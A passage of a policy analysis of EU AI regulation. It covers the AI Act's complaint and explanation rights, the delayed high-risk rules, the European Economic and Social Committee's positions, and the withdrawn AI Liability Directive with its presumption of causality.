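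The lawmakers added two rights. Under the first, in Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, one of the national bodies that enforce it. This right is wider than the one the Committee requested in that the complainant need not have suffered harm, but it does not cover harm caused by a system that complies with the Act.

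Article 86 of the AI Act concerns decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most systems listed in Annex III. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right to learn how much a software score counted.

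Neither article gives the person compensation or a new decision. Authorities must take complaints into account in their work, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer and gives complainants no right to challenge an authority that ignores them. Parliament's 2023 position included a right to go to court if an authority didn't handle a complaint or report on it within three months. Complainants now have to rely on whatever remedies national law offers.

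Consumer organisations can now also enforce the Act through collective lawsuits under the EU directive on representative actions, but this doesn't help workers in disputes with their employers.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The rules for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council approved it in June 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), from Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

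Most of the protections described above are therefore not yet in force:

- **Since 2 February 2025:** the AI literacy duty, which has applied in its weaker form since 27 July 2026.
- **Since 2 August 2026:** the right to complain under Article 85. The right to an explanation formally applies too, but it probably has little effect until the high-risk classification applies.
- **From 2 December 2027:** the requirements for Annex III systems and the duties of their deployers, including informing workers and training overseers.
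- **From 2 August 2028:** the same rules for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The delay could affect workers for longer than 16 months. Because of the exemption for older systems, a private employer that uses a hiring tool already on the market before December 2027 may never have to inform workers about it under the Act.

The Committee had pressed for stricter rules in 2021, but in March 2026 it supported a delay. In an opinion summarised in the EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, it recommended tying the deadlines to the availability of standards and the capacity of notified bodies. A member of the Employers' Group drafted the opinion, and the EESC adopted it unanimously. The European Commission replied in its own *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that any postponement had to have a clear time limit, and the lawmakers set fixed dates that don't depend on the standards. In the same reply, the Commission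 rejected simpler rules for AI that companies use internally, arguing that recruitment systems can affect people's rights and opportunities wherever companies use them.

The Committee had more success on registration. A provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it falls within an Annex III area, for instance because it performs only a narrow task. The Commission had proposed ending the duty to register such systems in the EU database. The Committee wanted their providers to remain transparent towards the authorities, and the lawmakers kept the duty but shortened the form.

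### The Committee's later position

Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act in December 2023. In *AI Act: a welcome milestone*, Sandra Parthie, president of the Committee's single market section, wrote that the deal contained "several crucial recommendations" from the 2021 opinion. The only example she gave was the ban on social scoring. She also praised the agreement on involving civil society in future decisions about AI, including in labour relations. This praise was generous, since the final Act requires employers only to inform workers.

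The EESC's later opinion, *Pro-worker AI*, went further. It called for new or amended laws to close gaps in workers' protection and keep humans in control, and proposed that providers assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before anyone used it. The opinion divided the members. In a counter-opinion, according to BIA, the Employers' Group argued that the EU should use AI to improve productivity and well-being at work within the existing legal framework.

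By January 2026 the members had found wording that nearly all of them could support. The opinion on the Apply AI Strategy, adopted by 212 votes to none with 8 abstentions, called for an EU framework on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and evaluate workers. The framework was to ensure transparency, accountability and redress while preserving "company-level flexibility". In March the Committee returned to the subject in an opinion on job quality, which the EESC (2026) presented as a plan to make work with AI safer and fairer.

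Parliament has also asked for a law on algorithmic management. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, the draft that Parliament's employment committee backed included a right to information and a duty to consult workers' representatives. The Commission promised to respond with legislation, subject to talks with the social partners, and planned to present a law on job quality by the end of 2026. Agence Europe's *Quality jobs* reports that Austria welcomed a European framework for AI at work, while Belgium, Sweden and Estonia opposed any new initiative that lacked a solid justification. BusinessEurope (2026), the European employers' federation, doubted that a single law on so many issues was the right approach.

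## The liability opinion and the burden of proof

The AI Act lets people complain about AI systems, but a person who wants compensation for harm usually has to sue under national liability law. In a fault-based claim, they must normally prove the defendant's fault, the damage, and that the fault caused the damage.

AI makes causation harder to prove because it adds a step between the fault and the harm. Suppose a developer trains a system on poor data, and the system produces a bad output that harms someone. The victim then has to show that the poor data led to that output. The draft AI Liability Directive, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), attributes the difficulty to the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI systems. So many people work on a system that a victim may not know whom to sue. The Commission feared that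 high costs and long proceedings would make some victims give up.

Companies also had reason to want clearer rules, because courts might stretch existing law unpredictably to reach a fair result. In a 2020 survey the Commission cited, 43% of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as an obstacle, making it their main external one.

### Access to evidence

Article 3 of the proposal would have let national courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system that might have caused damage. The order could go to the provider or to the user, the proposal's word for a deployer. A victim could request an order before suing, but only if the company had already refused a direct request and the victim presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Courts had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, and they could protect trade secrets, for example by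 restricting who could attend a hearing.

If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Refusing the victim's request before a court was involved would not trigger the presumption.

The Committee described this presumption too broadly. Point 5.4 of the European Economic and Social Committee's *Wniosek dotyczący dyrektywy Parlamentu Europejskiego i Rady w sprawie dostosowania przepisów* (2023), the Polish text of the liability opinion, says that people harmed by AI could rely on a presumption that operators had broken EU or national requirements. It omits the condition that the operator must first have disobeyed a court order. If the operator had not done so, the victim would have had to prove the breach. The omission may be loose drafting, since the opinion's summary of the proposal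 correctly says that only the causal link is presumed, once there is a breach. But anyone who read point 5.4 alone would think the directive offered victims much more than it did.

### The presumption of causality

Article 4 dealt with the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. A court would have presumed this link if three conditions were met:

- The victim proved the fault, or the court presumed it because the defendant had disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
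- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
- The victim proved that the output had led to the damage.

For example, the presumption might apply to a user who ignored safety instructions before an accident, but it would not apply to a provider who only failed to file paperwork with an authority.

The presumption could apply to providers of high-risk systems only for five failings: inadequate training data, poor transparency, a design that prevented effective human oversight, insufficient accuracy or security, and failure to correct or withdraw a faulty system at once. It could apply to professional users if they ignored the instructions or fed the system irrelevant data.

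For high-risk systems, the presumption would not apply if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. This gave companies a reason to keep good records and share them. For other systems, the presumption would apply only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. It would apply to people who used AI privately only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to. Any defendant could also rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

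### An example: a rejected job applicant

The Committee gave the example of a person who suffers discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment. It thought the directive would make compensation easier to get, though several legal hurdles would remain.

Suppose hiring software trained on past decisions has learned to mark women down, and it automatically rejects a qualified woman. She sues the software's provider.

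| What she needs | Under national fault rules alone | With the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's records | Depends on national procedure | A court can order disclosure if her claim is plausible |
| Proof of fault | She must prove it | She must prove a listed failing, such as inadequate training data, unless the provider disobeys a disclosure order |
| Proof that the fault led to her low score | She must prove it | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely, subject to the exceptions |
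| Proof that the score led to her rejection and to a loss that national law compensates | She must prove it | She must prove it |

The directive might not have covered a rejected job applicant if a recruiter had made the decision. Recital 15 excludes damage that follows from a human assessment when the AI system only gave information or advice. The Commission reasoned that causation is then no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That is doubtful if the recruiter just follows a score that nobody can explain. The exclusion also fits badly with the Committee's human-in-command principle, because a company could have taken its victims outside the directive by putting a person in charge of the final decision. The Committee didn't object to the recital, but it did ask for a legal definition of a decision made by a machine using AI, which could have clarified when the exclusion applied.

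Her position is better if she sues the employer. Under EU equality law, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. She still has to find those facts, and a disclosure order could have helped her.

Today she has to rely on national liability law and equality law. Under the AI Act's right to an explanation, she may eventually learn how much the score counted, but she won't get the provider's training records. She can't use the revised Product Liability Directive either, because discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim under it.

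### Why the Committee preferred a presumption

The Committee considered the presumption proportionate and preferred it to strict liability. It argued that a moderate rule would make AI easier to develop in the EU and that other countries might copy the rule. It also expected legal certainty to help start-ups and small companies, which have less access to legal advice than large ones.

The European Economic and Social Committee's *Opinions* lists Wautier Robyns de Schneidauer, of the Employers' Group, as rapporteur-general for the liability opinion (INT/1001). But only one member voted against the opinion, so the preference was not limited to the employers.

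The EESC did support strict liability for defective products that contain AI, in its opinion on the revised Product Liability Directive. It recalled that the EU had introduced no-fault liability in 1985 to deal with the growing use of technology. Supporters of a general strict liability rule for AI could make the same argument. The best answer is that product liability is narrower, since the victim must still prove a defect and can claim only for certain kinds of damage. A general rule could reach anyone who operated an AI system, even one with no defect.

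The Committee was cautious about presumptions in product cases too. It discussed a case against the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur, in which solid, precise and consistent evidence could establish a defect and a causal link even without scientific consensus. It accepted that judges must sometimes assess how probable a defect is, but it didn't want this to lead to an automatic presumption of causality.

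### What the Committee wanted to change

The Committee wanted it to be clear which damage victims could claim for. Besides injury and property damage, the directive would have covered harm such as discrimination, denial of access to care or education, and mistaken profiling by the police, but only where national law already compensated it. The EESC accepted this "minimal harmonisation", which let countries protect victims better than the directive required, but also asked for clear definitions and liability rules that were as uniform as possible.

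Those aims conflict. The Commission had deliberately left the definitions of "fault" and "damage" to national law, so the same loss could be compensated in one country but not in another. The Committee suggested that national judges refer disputed points to the EU's Court of Justice, but that court interprets EU law, so it could not have given 27 national concepts of damage a single meaning. The Committee's request for judges to be trained was more practical, though training would not have removed the differences either.

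The Committee also wanted easily accessible, free and mandatory out-of-court dispute resolution for AI claims. National bodies would run it and coordinate at EU level, as they do through FIN-NET for financial services disputes. The Committee pointed out that legal costs, procedures and the chances of a successful claim vary between countries and social classes. The proposal did not create such bodies. They might have helped people with small claims more than the presumption, which helps only those who can afford to go to court. The bodies would also have recorded settlements, which court judgments don't show.

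The Committee also wanted small retailers to have a right to recover, from the supplier at fault, any compensation they had to pay a customer for harm caused by AI. The proposed directive left the division of liability among several wrongdoers to national law.

The Committee agreed with the Commission that it was too early to make insurance compulsory. Insurers had little experience from which to set premiums. The same error could also occur across many systems and cause many claims at once, while insurers' capacity was limited. The Committee therefore asked the Commission to monitor the insurance market and wanted companies to document and report incidents, so that lawmakers could later judge whether compulsory insurance or strict liability was necessary. The proposal already included a monitoring programme. For cars, the Committee saw no need for significant new legislation, because compulsory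 motor insurance generally pays victims even when an autopilot fails. The insurer can then seek the money from the manufacturer.

The Committee wanted a review of the directive three years after it entered into force, rather than the five it said the Commission had proposed. The Commission's five years would actually have started only after the two-year deadline for member states to write the directive into national law, so the review could have come seven years after entry into force, which is a long time in AI. But three years would probably have been too soon, because the rules would have applied for only about a year and the member states' first monitoring data would not yet have been due.

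The remaining requests were smaller:

- a public information campaign about victims' rights, including explanatory material on social media
- certification of AI systems as safe and compatible with human interests
- a clear definition of high-risk activities that took environmental harm into account
- compensation for victims regardless of a system's risk category
- a role for the Committee in the review and in setting ethical standards

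The proposal partly achieved equal treatment of victims. The presumption of causality could apply to any AI system, but courts could order disclosure of evidence only for high-risk systems. The Committee supported protecting trade secrets during disclosure, as long as companies did not abuse that protection and respected whistleblowers' rights.

### Those who wanted strict liability

Many others wanted stronger liability rules than the Committee did. In the Commission's consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded thought strict liability disproportionate. Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who later became Parliament's rapporteur on the directive, drafted that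 resolution.

The Commission chose to ease the burden of proof first and consider strict liability at the review. It argued that the AI products most likely to endanger the public's lives, health or property were not yet widely available, though this argument would weaken as they spread. It also rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof because the higher liability risk might hamper innovation. Consumer organisations had called for such a reversal in the parallel debate on product liability.

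The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) reported that stakeholders and academics questioned whether the proposed directive would be adequate and effective. In September 2024 the service published an impact study that recommended covering general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports that the study also recommended that the Commission take account of Parliament's 2020 request. The study proposed turning the directive into a regulation on liability for software in general. Because a regulation applies directly in every member state, it would have addressed the Committee's worry about diverging national rules better than the directive the Committee supported.

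A later study for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), criticised the proposed directive as complex, inefficient and likely to apply in few cases, and called for a special strict liability rule instead. The example of the job applicant supports part of this criticism, since the presumption would have spared her only one step, and only after she had established the provider's fault. Strict liability would have removed the need to prove fault, but she would still have had to show that the system caused her loss.

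### Those who wanted no directive

Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, drafted the opinion of Parliament's Internal Market Committee, which advised the Legal Affairs Committee on the AI Liability Directive. He rejected the whole proposal. According to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, he argued that new legislation would harm business and that lawmakers should first see the full effect of the revised Product Liability Directive.

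Business groups had concerns about that law too. *Product liability and AI liability directives* (2023), by the employers' federation BusinessEurope, argued that it should cover only software embedded in products, and should apply strict liability to AI software only if the AI was high-risk. The federation also wanted the law to stay limited to material damage.

Złotowski's argument is reasonable where the two laws overlap, as when a defective robot injures someone. It works less well for discrimination. Waiting to see how product liability law performs won't show how to compensate a rejected job applicant, because that law doesn't cover her loss. Euronews (2025) reported that Voss ran a consultation on the directive in early 2025 and that one question mentioned immaterial harms. The question also included a warning that member states apply product liability law very differently, which could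 create high legal costs, especially for small companies.

### The withdrawal

Parliament suspended its work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent an updated version that matched the Act's wording, and in December members of the Legal Affairs Committee still disagreed about whether the EU needed common rules, according to the European Parliament. Discussions in the Council remained preliminary.

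In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it did not foresee an agreement. It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach.

The announcement divided the Internal Market Committee between right and left at a meeting on 18 February, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. Złotowski repeated his rejection of the text there. The committee still kept working on its opinion. On 20 May it rejected the directive by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*, and called on the Legal Affairs Committee to do the same. The vote, three months after the Commission's announcement, suggested that the Commission was right about the lack of agreement.

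The EESC's timeline dates the formal withdrawal of the proposed directive to 6 October 2025, before the plenary vote that Parliament had planned for February 2026. Lawmakers therefore never decided on the Committee's requests.

### What product liability law covers

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, AI and defects caused by software updates, as Insurance Europe's *Updated key messages on the Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* explains. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Businesses can't claim for their own losses, and no one can claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone.

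If a defective AI heating controller burns down a family's house, for example, the family can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault. They need another legal basis to claim compensation if an AI system wrongly denies them a loan.

This law contains two measures that closely resemble those in the withdrawn directive. Courts can order disclosure of evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. The Committee supported both measures as part of a balance between the interests of victims and manufacturers that it wanted lawmakers to keep.

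The law also contains counterparts to a few of the Committee's requests from the liability opinion. Under national law, a company that has compensated a victim can seek the money from other companies liable for the same damage. This gives small retailers some of the protection the Committee wanted, though only for defective products. The Commission must review the law by December 2030, six years after it entered into force, and report to the Committee and the lawmakers. The law does not create the free dispute resolution bodies that the Committee requested.
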